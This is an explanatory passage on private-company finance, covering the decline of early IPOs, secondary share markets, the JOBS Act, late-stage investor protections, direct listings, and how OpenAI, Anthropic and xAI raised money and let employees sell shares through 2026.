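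The typical company that listed in the 2010s was older and had far higher sales than earlier ones, having spent private investors' money to grow. The extra years did not make companies more likely to be profitable, though. Nearly every technology company that listed in 1980 was making money, but fewer than a quarter of those that listed in 2025 were.

### Facebook and the private marketplaces

When a company stays private for twelve years, some employees wait most of that time to be paid for their shares. According to a Columbia Business School brief on a later review by Ewens and Farre-Mensa, many early employees and investors want easier ways to cash out than private markets usually allow.

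The SEC made reselling somewhat easier in 2008, when it cut the Rule 144 waiting period for unrestricted sales by outside holders from two years to one. Around the same time, two websites, SecondMarket and SharesPost, began matching sellers of private shares with accredited investors. Facebook was the most heavily traded company on SecondMarket, and many of the sellers were former employees.

Sales took longer than on a stock exchange. The buyer and seller agreed on a price and sent the contract to Facebook, which had a right of first refusal, meaning it could buy the shares itself on the same terms. If it declined, its lawyers recorded the transfer. Buyers had no audited accounts to study. Each new buyer could also add a name to the shareholder list, bringing the company closer to 500 holders.

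Some investors bought through SPVs instead. In January 2011, Goldman Sachs invested in Facebook and set up a vehicle for its wealthy clients, charging them a 4% placement fee and 5% of any profit. It then excluded American clients, because heavy press coverage meant the sale might break the ban on advertising private share sales. The SEC could also count each investor in an SPV as a separate holder if the SPV's main purpose was to avoid the 500-holder rule. Facebook said it expected to pass 500 holders during 2011 in any case, and would have to start publishing accounts by the end of April 2012. It filed for an IPO in February 2012.

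In March 2012 the SEC charged SharesPost with acting as an unregistered broker. It also accused the managers of several funds that held Facebook shares of taking undisclosed fees. SPV investors are poorly placed to notice such fees because they deal with the organiser, not the company.

They may also misunderstand what they are buying. Gornall and Strebulaev describe how EquityZen, a later marketplace, offered a stake in a fund that would hold common shares in the shopping company Wish. EquityZen advertised the price of $49 a share as 20.6% below what recent investors had paid, but those investors had bought preferred stock. If another company had bought Wish for $750 million, the recent investors would have got their money back and the common shares would have been worth nothing.

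### The 2012 law

On 5 April 2012, six weeks before Facebook's shares began to trade, President Obama signed the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act, which would have let the company delay its IPO.

The act raised the shareholder limit. A company now has to register a class of shares once it has either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors, according to the SEC's *Changes to Exchange Act Registration Requirements* (2016). Holders' accredited status is determined at the end of the company's financial year, not when they bought their shares.

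The other change mattered more to companies that pay their staff in shares. The count now leaves out people who received their shares under an employee compensation plan, in a sale exempt from SEC registration. The SEC had already exempted most private companies' employee options from the rule in 2007. After 2012 a company could give actual shares to thousands of employees and still have only a few hundred holders under the rule. Under these rules, Google's hiring would not have forced it to publish its accounts in 2004.

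The exemption covers employees who received the shares, but generally not outsiders who buy from them. If 600 employees each sell a few shares to a different small investor, the company may gain 600 new holders, rather than the one it would gain if they all sold to a single fund. This gave companies a good reason to discourage open trading on marketplaces and to organise sales to a few large buyers themselves.

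Congress also wanted the JOBS Act to make listing easier, and Obama told business owners at the signing that it would. The act introduced the confidential draft filing that Quillmere used, which was at first available only to companies with revenue below $1 billion.

### Tender offers and the new buyers

Facebook had already tried an organised sale in 2009. In May, Digital Sky Technologies (DST), a Russian investment firm, bought $200 million of preferred stock from the company at a valuation of $10 billion. In July it offered to buy at least $100 million of common stock from employees at $14.77 a share, which valued Facebook at only $6.5 billion. The employees got cash three years before the IPO.

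A company has much more control over a tender offer than over sales on a marketplace. It can choose the buyers, decide which employees may take part and limit how much each sells. Federal rules require the offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, which gives employees time to consider it. After Facebook's IPO, SecondMarket moved towards running tender offers for companies, and the stock exchange operator Nasdaq bought it in 2015.

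The mix of investors also changed. Investors other than traditional venture funds supplied more than three-quarters of late-stage private money in 2015, according to *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs* (2020), a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. Private equity funds, the largest group, invested $235 million in late-stage start-ups in 1995 and $8.4 billion in 2015.

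Mutual funds were a smaller but more surprising group, since they manage ordinary people's savings and have to let them withdraw money on any business day. As more companies delayed their IPOs, these funds risked missing years of growth, so some bought shares before the IPO. In 2015 Fidelity invested more than $1.3 billion in private companies valued above $1 billion, more than any American venture fund did that year, according to Gornall and Strebulaev.

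The largest buyer arrived in 2017, when the Japanese company SoftBank opened its Vision Fund with $93 billion in commitments, nearly half of them from Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The total was almost three times what all late-stage American start-ups had raised in 2015. SoftBank could replace an IPO by funding a company and buying shares from its existing shareholders, and it did some of both at Uber. In January 2018, a group led by SoftBank bought $1.25 billion of new Uber shares at the company's earlier valuation of close to $70 billion. The group also bought roughly $8 billion of existing shares from employees and early investors at $33 each, about 30% below the price of the new shares.

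Most of the money therefore went to existing shareholders, at a valuation of about $48 billion, while Uber could still say it had raised money at its old valuation. Uber still faced pressure to list. As part of the negotiations, its board set 2019 as the target for an IPO, and the company listed in May of that year.

### What late investors asked for

Large late investors usually wanted protection in case their shares turned out to be worth less than they had paid. In 30% of the 135 companies that Gornall and Strebulaev studied, the newest investors ranked ahead of every other shareholder. In 15% they had an IPO ratchet, a promise of extra shares if the IPO price falls below a set level. In 24% they could refuse to convert their preferred stock in an IPO priced at less than half of what they had paid, which could in practice let them block the IPO.

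To estimate what a company is worth, Gornall and Strebulaev work backwards from the latest round. They know how much its investors paid. From the company's legal filings, they also know how much those investors would receive at any given sale or IPO value. They then search for the value of the whole company at which the investors' rights would be worth exactly what they paid, assuming that the company is sold, listed or closed after four years on average and that its value swings widely in the meantime. With that value, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. Common shares had it worst, with the latest round's price on average 56% above their estimated value. (DST's preferred price for Facebook in 2009 was about 54% above its common price, which is surprisingly close.)

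Square, the payments company, shows how a ratchet works:

1. In October 2014 it sold 9.7 million preferred shares at $15.46 each, raising $150 million. With 388 million shares in total, its post-money valuation was $6 billion.
2. The new investors received a guarantee of at least $18.56 worth of common stock per share in an IPO, a 20% profit. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that, with this and other protections, the whole company was worth about $2.2 billion and a common share $5.62.
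3. In November 2015 Square listed at $9 a share. To receive $18.56, an investor needed 2.06 common shares for each preferred share.
4. The 9.7 million preferred shares therefore became about 20 million common shares instead of 9.7 million. The extra 10.3 million were worth $93 million at the IPO price.

Nobody paid Square for those extra shares, so the other shareholders bore the cost through dilution. They lost about 3.5% of the company's $2.66 billion pre-IPO value, which was unwelcome but not ruinous. Employees who had relied on the $6 billion figure probably had a bigger shock. An option to buy a share at $9.11 had seemed worth $6.34, the difference between that price and the share price in the latest funding round. At the IPO price of $9, the option was worth nothing if exercised that day.

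A ratchet affects when a company lists, because the investor receives more extra shares as the IPO price falls. Founders and staff have a reason to wait until the price is above the guaranteed level, even if they would like to sell sooner. The investor has less reason to wait, since it still gets the guaranteed amount at a lower IPO price, though only on paper until it sells.

A conversion veto gives late investors more direct power. Under the terms of one SpaceX funding round, preferred holders did not have to convert their shares in an IPO that valued the company below $6 billion. If a company is worth less than its investors paid, they may prefer a sale to an IPO, because they can use their liquidation preference in a sale but lose it if they convert in an IPO. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that Uber's fair value in 2016, at its $68 billion valuation, would have been $45 billion instead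 of $61 billion if its latest investors had been able to veto any IPO below the price they paid.

Most vetoes were much weaker than that. Although 92 of the 135 companies had some kind of conversion exemption, the median one applied only if the company had lost three-quarters of its value. The estimates also assume that investors would use their vetoes. If they never did, the median overvaluation would fall from 37% to 27%, so the size of the overvaluation depends a good deal on the model, though the finding that companies were overvalued doesn't.

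These terms also allowed companies to report a rising valuation in bad times. In August 2008, after three failed launches, SpaceX sold shares at $3.88, up from $3.00 the year before. It promised the buyers that if the company were sold, they would get twice their money back before any other shareholders were paid. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that the company's value had fallen by 67% while its post-money valuation rose by 36%. They note that SpaceX may have offered these terms simply because it was hard to raise money in a financial crisis.

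### Spotify and Slack list without raising money

By 2018 a successful company could have plenty of private cash and still have shareholders who wanted to sell. The music service Spotify had about €1.5 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2017. In 2016 it had borrowed $1 billion on terms that made delaying a listing expensive. The lenders could convert the debt into shares at a 20% discount to the price of a future IPO. After the first year, the discount grew by 2.5 percentage points every six months until Spotify listed, and the interest rate rose too. Spotify had exchanged all of this debt for shares by early 2018, so it could list without meeting those terms.

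On 3 April 2018 Spotify became the first large technology company to list directly on the New York Stock Exchange. Unlike Quillmere, it had no underwriters to set a price the evening before trading began. It registered existing shares with the SEC, held a public presentation for investors and let its shareholders decide whether to sell.

The exchange published a reference price of $132 for Spotify's shares, based on recent private trades, but nobody had to buy or sell at that price. On the morning of the listing, a trading firm matched orders from buyers with orders from existing shareholders until it found a price, $165.90, at which enough shares would change hands. The shares closed the day at $149.01. Almost all holders could sell straight away because there was no general lock-up. About 30 million of the company's 178 million shares traded that day, so most shareholders did not sell immediately.

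The workplace messaging company Slack also went public through a direct listing, in June 2019. Its reference price was $26, and the shares opened at $38.50. In an IPO at $26, investors who bought from the underwriters would have gained the $12.50 difference. In the direct listing, Slack's existing shareholders could sell at $38.50. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage over an IPO, because underwriters would probably have raised the price if orders had been that strong. Slack received no money from these trades, but it had raised $427 million privately less than a year before.

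Direct listings remained rare. Ritter counts 13 by technology companies up to 2025, five of them in 2021, compared with 3,365 technology IPOs since 1980. None of the 13 raised money, according to Ritter's data. In December 2020 the SEC allowed the New York Stock Exchange to let companies sell new shares in a direct listing, but companies that wanted to raise money still nearly always chose an IPO, where underwriters find the buyers in advance.

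## How the AI labs raised private money, 2015 to 2026

Spotify and Slack could go public without selling new shares because they already had the cash they needed. The AI labs needed far more money than these earlier companies, but for years they also raised it privately. In March 2026 OpenAI announced a single round of $122 billion, about a hundred times what Google had received from its IPO.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab funded by donations. Its backers, including Elon Musk, pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million. Amazon provided computing resources at the founding, according to GeekWire. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Both companies sold shares to investors from the beginning.

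The table lists the three labs' main rounds. An asterisk marks a figure that the lab did not announce itself.

| Date | Lab | Amount | Post-money valuation | Lead or main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI | $1 billion | not announced | Microsoft |
| May 2021 | Anthropic (Series A) | $124 million | not announced | Jaan Tallinn |
| April 2022 | Anthropic (Series B) | $580 million | not announced | Sam Bankman-Fried |
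| January 2023 | OpenAI | $10 billion* | not announced | Microsoft |
| May 2023 | Anthropic (Series C) | $450 million | not announced | Spark Capital |
| 2023 to 2024 | Anthropic (convertible notes) | $8 billion | not announced | Amazon |
| May 2024 | xAI (Series B) | $6 billion | $24 billion* | Valor, Vy Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital |
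| December 2024 | xAI (Series C) | $6 billion | about $50 billion* | Andreessen Horowitz, BlackRock, Fidelity, Sequoia |
| March 2025 | Anthropic (Series E) | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank |
| July 2025 | xAI | $5 billion, plus $5 billion of debt* | not announced | not announced |
| September 2025 | Anthropic (Series F) | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ |
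| January 2026 | xAI (Series E) | $20 billion | about $230 billion* | Valor, StepStone, Fidelity, Qatar Investment Authority |
| February 2026 | Anthropic (Series G) | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | SoftBank and five co-leads; Amazon and Nvidia |
| May 2026 | Anthropic (Series H) | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia |

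xAI's series ends there because SpaceX bought it in February 2026, paying in shares, so xAI's investors got their listing through SpaceX's in June. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook, lists the value of xAI in that merger as $250 billion. Rolfes also divided each lab's annual revenue rate by the equity it had raised. Anthropic had 37 cents of revenue for each dollar raised, OpenAI 16 cents and xAI 7 cents.

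The amounts in the table differ from the cash each lab received. The Series H that Anthropic (2026) announced included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon. OpenAI (2026) described its $122 billion as "committed capital", and $35 billion of that initially depended on conditions. Estimates of Anthropic's total also vary, probably because people count convertible notes and promises differently. The share marketplace Forge Global lists $118 billion on its *Anthropic stock* page, Rolfes gave $126.8 billion in June, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites $141 billion from the prospectus.

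### Paying for computing in advance

An AI lab needs thousands of chips to train a model and more chips to answer customers' requests, whereas Microsoft in 1986 could make another copy of a program for almost nothing. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). In the first half of 2026 that share had fallen to 55%, but revenue had reached $16.3 billion, so Anthropic still spent about $9 billion.

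The labs' promises about future spending are much larger. A cloud company has to order chips and build data centres long before a lab uses them, so it wants the lab to sign for years of capacity. Under such contracts, Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the suppliers deliver, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic also rents computing from its competitor SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though Rolfes notes that either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

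Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. By November 2025, OpenAI had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Inks $38 Billion Deal With OpenAI for Nvidia Chips* (2025).

Anthropic had spent little of its investors' money. Rolfes wrote in June that it had "deployed" $126.8 billion without generating any cash. But according to Mowshowitz, the prospectus showed in October that Anthropic still had $131 billion on hand and that its cash flow had been positive in the first half of the year. So the private rounds mostly paid for a reserve. Suppliers are presumably more willing to build data centres for a customer with such a reserve, and Anthropic needs it if its revenue grows more slowly than its bills.

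### Amazon pays OpenAI, and OpenAI pays Amazon

Some of the labs' biggest investors are also their suppliers. Amazon's dealings with OpenAI show how the cash moves:

1. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, $38 billion over seven years for access to Nvidia chips.
2. On 27 February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. On the same day, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its AWS contract. It also committed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. (A large nuclear plant produces about 1 gigawatt.)
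3. Amazon paid OpenAI $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and the last $21.3 billion in July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*.
4. OpenAI pays AWS as the contracts run. Spread evenly, the two contracts would cost about $18 billion a year, although the actual payments will probably start lower and rise as Amazon delivers more chips.

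Amazon's $50 billion would cover nearly three years of those average payments, or 36% of the $138 billion total. OpenAI has to get the other $88 billion from customers, lenders or other investors. In return, Amazon holds about 5% of OpenAI, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement with Amazon, which had invested $18 billion in it by October 2026. Anthropic owes AWS, Amazon's cloud business, $110 billion by April 2036. Anthropic's suppliers also sell its models to their own customers. Cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

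Broadcom finances Anthropic, its chip customer, by taking notes instead of cash for quarterly chip rent. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of these notes (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). They normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic pays $1 billion of rent this way, it will owe about $1.31 billion three years later.

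### Is this circular?

Critics call these deals circular because the supplier's money comes back to it as sales. Fortune (2025) quoted one critic, Charles Fitzgerald, on an earlier proposal for Amazon to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. He saw it more as a financing scheme than as venture capital, covering the gap between what OpenAI had promised to buy and what it could afford. Amazon would report $10 billion of new cloud revenue, and OpenAI would get $10 billion of free computing.

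The computing isn't free, because OpenAI gives up shares for it and its other shareholders own a smaller part of the company. A stronger version of the objection is that Amazon can accept a higher share price than other investors would. Suppose it costs Amazon 60 cents to provide computing that it sells for a dollar, and OpenAI spends all of Amazon's $50 billion investment at AWS. Amazon gets the $50 billion back as revenue and spends $30 billion providing the service, so it has acquired $50 billion of shares for $30 billion. A pension fund would have to pay the full price for the same shares. A round full of suppliers may therefore produce a valuation that nobody else would have agreed to.

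This only works for sales Amazon would not have made without investing. OpenAI signed its first AWS contract months before Amazon's investment, so Amazon would probably have sold OpenAI a lot of computing anyway.

The labs also differ in how much of their funding came from suppliers. Amazon and Nvidia provided $80 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion, according to the amounts in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). In Anthropic's Series H, the cloud companies provided $15 billion of $65 billion, and the memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix invested undisclosed amounts. Most of the rest came from investment firms with no chips or cloud services to sell, so the $965 billion valuation is harder to attribute to suppliers.

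The companies argue that the arrangement benefits both sides. OpenAI secures years of computing, and Amazon gets a very large customer for a chip that competes with Nvidia's. Amazon's investment is also not a loan, so OpenAI doesn't have to repay it if growth disappoints. The labs also have real customers. OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in March 2026, more than its average AWS bill, though it has several other suppliers to pay.

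If OpenAI stops growing, Amazon, as both its supplier and investor, loses a customer at the same time as its shares in OpenAI fall in value. When the AI labs do well, Amazon gains from both sales and its investments. Amazon reported a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026 (Rijo, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, 2026). In the second quarter, it reported a further $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from revaluing its investments (FashionUnited, *Amazon Q2 net sales jump 20 percent as cloud and retail surge*, 2026). Amazon could report these gains without anyone selling shares.

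Outsiders have trouble checking such figures. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen investment or supply relationships, but both sides had named only four of them. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differed by $15.7 billion.

### OpenAI's capped profit

OpenAI's nonprofit parent created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019 because donations would not cover the computing it wanted. The nonprofit limited how much investors could earn, to keep its mission ahead of their interests. Under this structure, OpenAI could not have sold Amazon ordinary preferred stock before October 2025.

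OpenAI's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. A fund that invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it expected to set lower multiples for later investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

The cap of 100 times made little practical difference for years, but it would have been a serious problem in an IPO. Shares on an exchange have to be interchangeable, and OpenAI's investors had different caps depending on when they invested. Each cap was also based on the original investment and didn't rise with the price a later buyer paid. If a stake could pay out only another $10 million, nobody would pay more than $10 million for it, however successful OpenAI became. Such a stake is closer to a risky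 bond than to a share in a growing company, and public investors buy technology shares mainly for growth.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI replaced this structure with a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Such a company can issue ordinary shares, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the board and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft received about 27%, and staff and other investors received the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

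Whether the nonprofit gained depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The total of the old caps is not public, but suppose it was $500 billion. Under a simplified version of the old structure, the nonprofit would get nothing from the first $500 billion OpenAI paid out and everything after that. With 26% of the shares, it gets 26% of all payouts. If OpenAI pays out $400 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit gets $104 billion instead of nothing. If OpenAI pays out $2 trillion, the nonprofit gets $520 billion instead of $1.5 trillion. In this example, the new structure is worse for the nonprofit once total payouts pass about $676 billion. The nonprofit's right to extra shares would recover some of the difference, while selling new shares to investors reduces its percentage.

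GeekWire reports that, under its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's computing and let OpenAI develop products with other companies. In exchange, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The Amazon deal four months later would hardly have been possible without those changes.

The conversion removed the main legal obstacle to a listing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that day that an IPO was the most likely path because the company would need so much capital. Anthropic never had to convert because it has been a public benefit corporation with uncapped shares since its early days.

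### Money that depended on restructuring

OpenAI's investors had been pressing for the conversion through the terms of their rounds.

According to press reports at the time, investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024 received convertible notes, which would become shares if OpenAI became a conventional for-profit company and removed the cap. If it failed to do so within two years, they could ask for their money back. OpenAI's announcement confirmed the amount and the $157 billion valuation, which Fortune (2024) also reported, but did not mention this condition.

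The condition on the next round is better documented because SoftBank, a listed company, disclosed it. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, of which it planned to have other investors supply $10 billion. The first $10 billion was due in April and the rest in December. SoftBank could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025. OpenAI restructured two months before the deadline, and SoftBank completed its payment in December.

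These terms made it expensive for the nonprofit's board to refuse. By mid-2025, OpenAI stood to lose many billions of dollars of SoftBank's money within months, and holders of the 2024 notes might have asked for another $6.6 billion back the following year. OpenAI was spending more than it earned and had no obvious way to replace that money.

OpenAI's board still had some discretion. The company originally planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. SoftBank paid in full anyway. Investors evidently cared more about removing the cap on their returns and getting ordinary shares than about who appointed the directors.

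### Money that depended on a listing

Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) confirms that its $50 billion commitment to OpenAI had two separate parts, a first $15 billion and a further $35 billion. Amazon could buy the shares in the second part whenever it liked, but had to buy them all if OpenAI met "specified milestones" or completed an IPO or direct listing in the United States, whichever came first. The obligation would lapse if neither had happened by the end of 2028.

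Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) contrasts these terms with the February headlines, which counted Amazon's entire $50 billion as money OpenAI had raised.

Under the listing condition, according to GeekWire, which read the agreement, OpenAI could send Amazon a notice after filing confidentially for an IPO. Amazon then had to pay within four weeks of the notice or five business days of the public S-1, whichever was later. OpenAI filed confidentially on 8 June 2026, according to Rolfes, but the deadline could not arrive without a public S-1. Amazon's obligation to pay the $35 billion would also end if the two companies ended their agreement to develop products together.

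The other milestone is still secret because Amazon blacked out the definition in its filing. Several news outlets speculated that it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Altman seemed to deny this when he told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached", but his statement may not rule out a deal that pays out at AGI.

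While this condition was in force, a listing would have brought OpenAI $35 billion, separate from any money it raised by selling shares to the public. That gave the company a strong reason to list by 2028, especially with bills as large as its own. It also changed the purpose of an IPO, since the biggest payment could come from a private investor who had agreed to the price months or years earlier.

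Amazon had bought all the remaining shares by 31 July, even though OpenAI had not listed. PYMNTS notes that Amazon gave no reason, but 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), a machine-written Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, offers a possible one. It reports that OpenAI had met neither condition, and that Amazon agreed to pay once OpenAI had renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April, which allowed AWS to serve OpenAI. If that is right, Amazon was more worried about whether OpenAI could become a full customer than about whether it would list.

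Amazon's early payment removed a reason for OpenAI to hurry its IPO. Later that year, OpenAI decided to wait until 2027, and it raised more private money in the meantime. No public evidence shows that the payment caused the delay, but delaying would have been a harder choice if $35 billion had still depended on the IPO.

Anthropic's suppliers set different conditions. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and Amazon has tied money to how much computing capacity Anthropic takes. Rijo found both sets of terms in the exhibits to the prospectus, with the targets blacked out. These conditions give a lab reason to sell more and buy more chips. They encourage an IPO only indirectly, if the lab needs money from public investors to grow fast enough.

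### When the investors need their money back

Most venture funds last ten years, which also puts pressure on a company's board to list. A typical fund collects promises of money from pension funds, universities and rich families. It invests for the first few years and sells its holdings over the rest, with perhaps a year or two of extensions. Its managers usually keep about 20% of the profit, but they mostly receive it after their investors have been paid. They also need to show past payouts when they raise their next fund.

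A fund raised in 2018 that joined OpenAI's first for-profit round in 2019 reaches the end of its ten years in 2028, which is close enough for its managers to want a date for the IPO. Most of the labs' money is much newer. According to Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), Anthropic had raised about $11 billion by the end of 2024, so more than 90% of its total had arrived within the past two years. Few of its investors can have been near the end of a fund's life in 2026, so this pressure alone explains little about why Anthropic listed when it did.

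A fund's managers may also prefer to wait if they expect the shares to double again, because selling early would reduce the value of their own 20%. They can sometimes sell to another private investor, as employees did in the labs' tender offers, or move the shares into a new fund. Sequoia, which has invested in all three labs, changed its structure in 2021 so it could hold shares beyond the usual ten-year limit.

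T. Rowe Price and Fidelity, which manage many mutual funds, invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. American mutual funds may not buy more hard-to-sell assets once these make up 15% of the fund. For example, a $1 billion fund might hold $100 million of a lab's private shares. If those shares triple in value and everything else stays the same, they make up $300 million of a $1.2 billion fund, or 25%. The fund must then report the breach and plan how to get back under the limit. A listing would solve this without the fund selling anything, because listed shares normally count as easy to sell. A rising valuation therefore increases the pressure to list, even if the lab has plenty of cash.

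Unlike investment funds, suppliers such as Amazon and Nvidia don't have to return clients' money on request or by a set date, so they can hold their shares in a lab indefinitely. They also make money from the lab's purchases. As suppliers provide more of a lab's capital, its board probably has more freedom to keep it private.

None of these investors can bring about an IPO just by voting for one. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting Class N stock. Investors have the most influence over the next funding round, when the lab needs their money and they can attach a deadline to it.

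## Employee shares and tender offers at the labs, 2019 to 2026

Employees had leverage because they could resign and the labs were competing for a small number of researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic paid their staff largely in equity, then arranged sales that let employees turn some of it into cash. By August 2026, before either company had listed, those sales had paid out roughly $21 billion.

### What the employees owned

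When OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019, it gave staff profit participation units (PPUs) instead of ordinary shares or options. A PPU was a claim on part of OpenAI's future profits. OpenAI said at the time that it would cap employees' returns as well as investors'. The company had no profits to share, so in practice owners could get cash for their units only by selling them in a sale that OpenAI organised.

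The units vested over four years, so someone who left after two years kept half of the original grant and lost the rest. The units became ordinary stock in the October 2025 restructuring. That December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped a rule that recruits had to stay for six months before any of their equity vested. The change made joining OpenAI less risky and meant that recruits gave up less equity if they left early.

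Anthropic was a more conventional company from the start and could give its staff options, and later RSUs. Options can make it expensive to resign. Employees who leave an American company normally keep their vested options, but they lose a valuable tax treatment if they wait more than three months to use them. Many companies cancel unused options at about that point. Suppose an engineer leaves with 20,000 options at $2 each when the shares are worth $50. Buying the shares costs $40,000, and the engineer may also owe tax on the paper gain of $960,000. If the company is private and has no sale planned, the engineer has to find that money elsewhere.

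RSUs with a listing condition cause the opposite problem. Leaving costs the engineer nothing, but the shares may never arrive.

Anthropic's employees, other than the co-founders, also get a new Class E stock, according to the company's prospectus. The stock lets them vote on a few matters, but they can't turn it into cash and it gives them no claim on the company's profits.

### The main sales

| Date | Lab | Valuation | Buyers | Who could sell, and how much each | Total sold |
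|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | about $29 billion | venture funds | not announced | about $300 million |
| Early 2024 | OpenAI | about $86 billion | group led by Thrive Capital | not announced | not announced |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI | $157 billion ($210 a unit) | SoftBank | current staff up to $10 million, former staff at least $2 million | about $1.5 billion |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | $61.5 billion | Anthropic | staff of two years or more, up to 20% of their equity and $2 million | not announced |
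| October 2025 | OpenAI | $500 billion | Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price | current and former staff, up to $30 million after holding for two years | $6.6 billion |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | $350 billion before new money | outside investors | current and former staff | less than the $5 billion to $6 billion planned |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | OpenAI | current and former staff | about $7 billion |

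OpenAI also held smaller sales. In *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares*, Mascarenhas describes one in which SoftBank bought about $240 million of shares from a small group of current and former employees. That brought the total since 2021 to nearly $3 billion, while OpenAI was still negotiating its $40 billion funding round.

Reports of the same sale often give different valuations. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that investors had valued Anthropic at $58 billion before its first buyback, and that OpenAI planned its 2026 sale at $730 billion. Both figures are pre-money, while the table gives post-money valuations for these two sales. The employees' price per share is the same either way.

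In late 2024 OpenAI's staff could sell up to $2 billion of units, but SoftBank had agreed to buy only $1.6 billion (Fortune, 2024). If too many people wanted to sell, former employees would be allowed to sell less than the $10 million limit. The price of $210 per unit was in line with the funding round two months earlier. That was generous compared with Facebook in 2009, when employees got about a third less per share than investors had just paid for preferred stock.

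A year later, buyer demand no longer limited how much staff could sell. OpenAI had planned to let staff sell $6 billion of shares and raised this to $10.3 billion, but they sold only about two-thirds of the larger amount, according to Gilbert (2025). More than 600 people took part, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal. The average was about $11 million per person, according to Tech Brew. The 75 largest sellers sold about $2.25 billion in total, a third of all sales, which leaves an average of around $8 million for each of the others.

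OpenAI bought back $7 billion of employee shares itself in August 2026, after inviting outside investors to buy in earlier sales, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026), a Chinese news report. Unlike a sale to outsiders, a buyback uses money the company could have spent on computing. The buyback equaled nearly 6% of the $122 billion that investors had committed in March, so a small part of that round in effect went to employees.

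Anthropic's employee share sale in early 2026 ran alongside its Series G. Gülen (2026), in *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*, says it was open to both current and former employees. Staff sold less than investors wanted to buy. 金融界, citing the technology news site The Information, reports that some may have held back because they expected to do better by waiting for the IPO. At the Series H in May, investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion before new money, more than two and a half times the valuation used in the sale, which gave employees who had waited a large gain on paper.

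### Where the $14 billion figure comes from

OpenAI and Anthropic employees and early investors cashed out an estimated $14 billion over about five years. Wilson traces the estimate to an article that The Information published on 14 June 2026, based on the publication's own reporting and PitchBook data. Several outlets reported that month that staff had cashed out the $14 billion, and the headline of Wilson's article also attributes the whole sum to staff.

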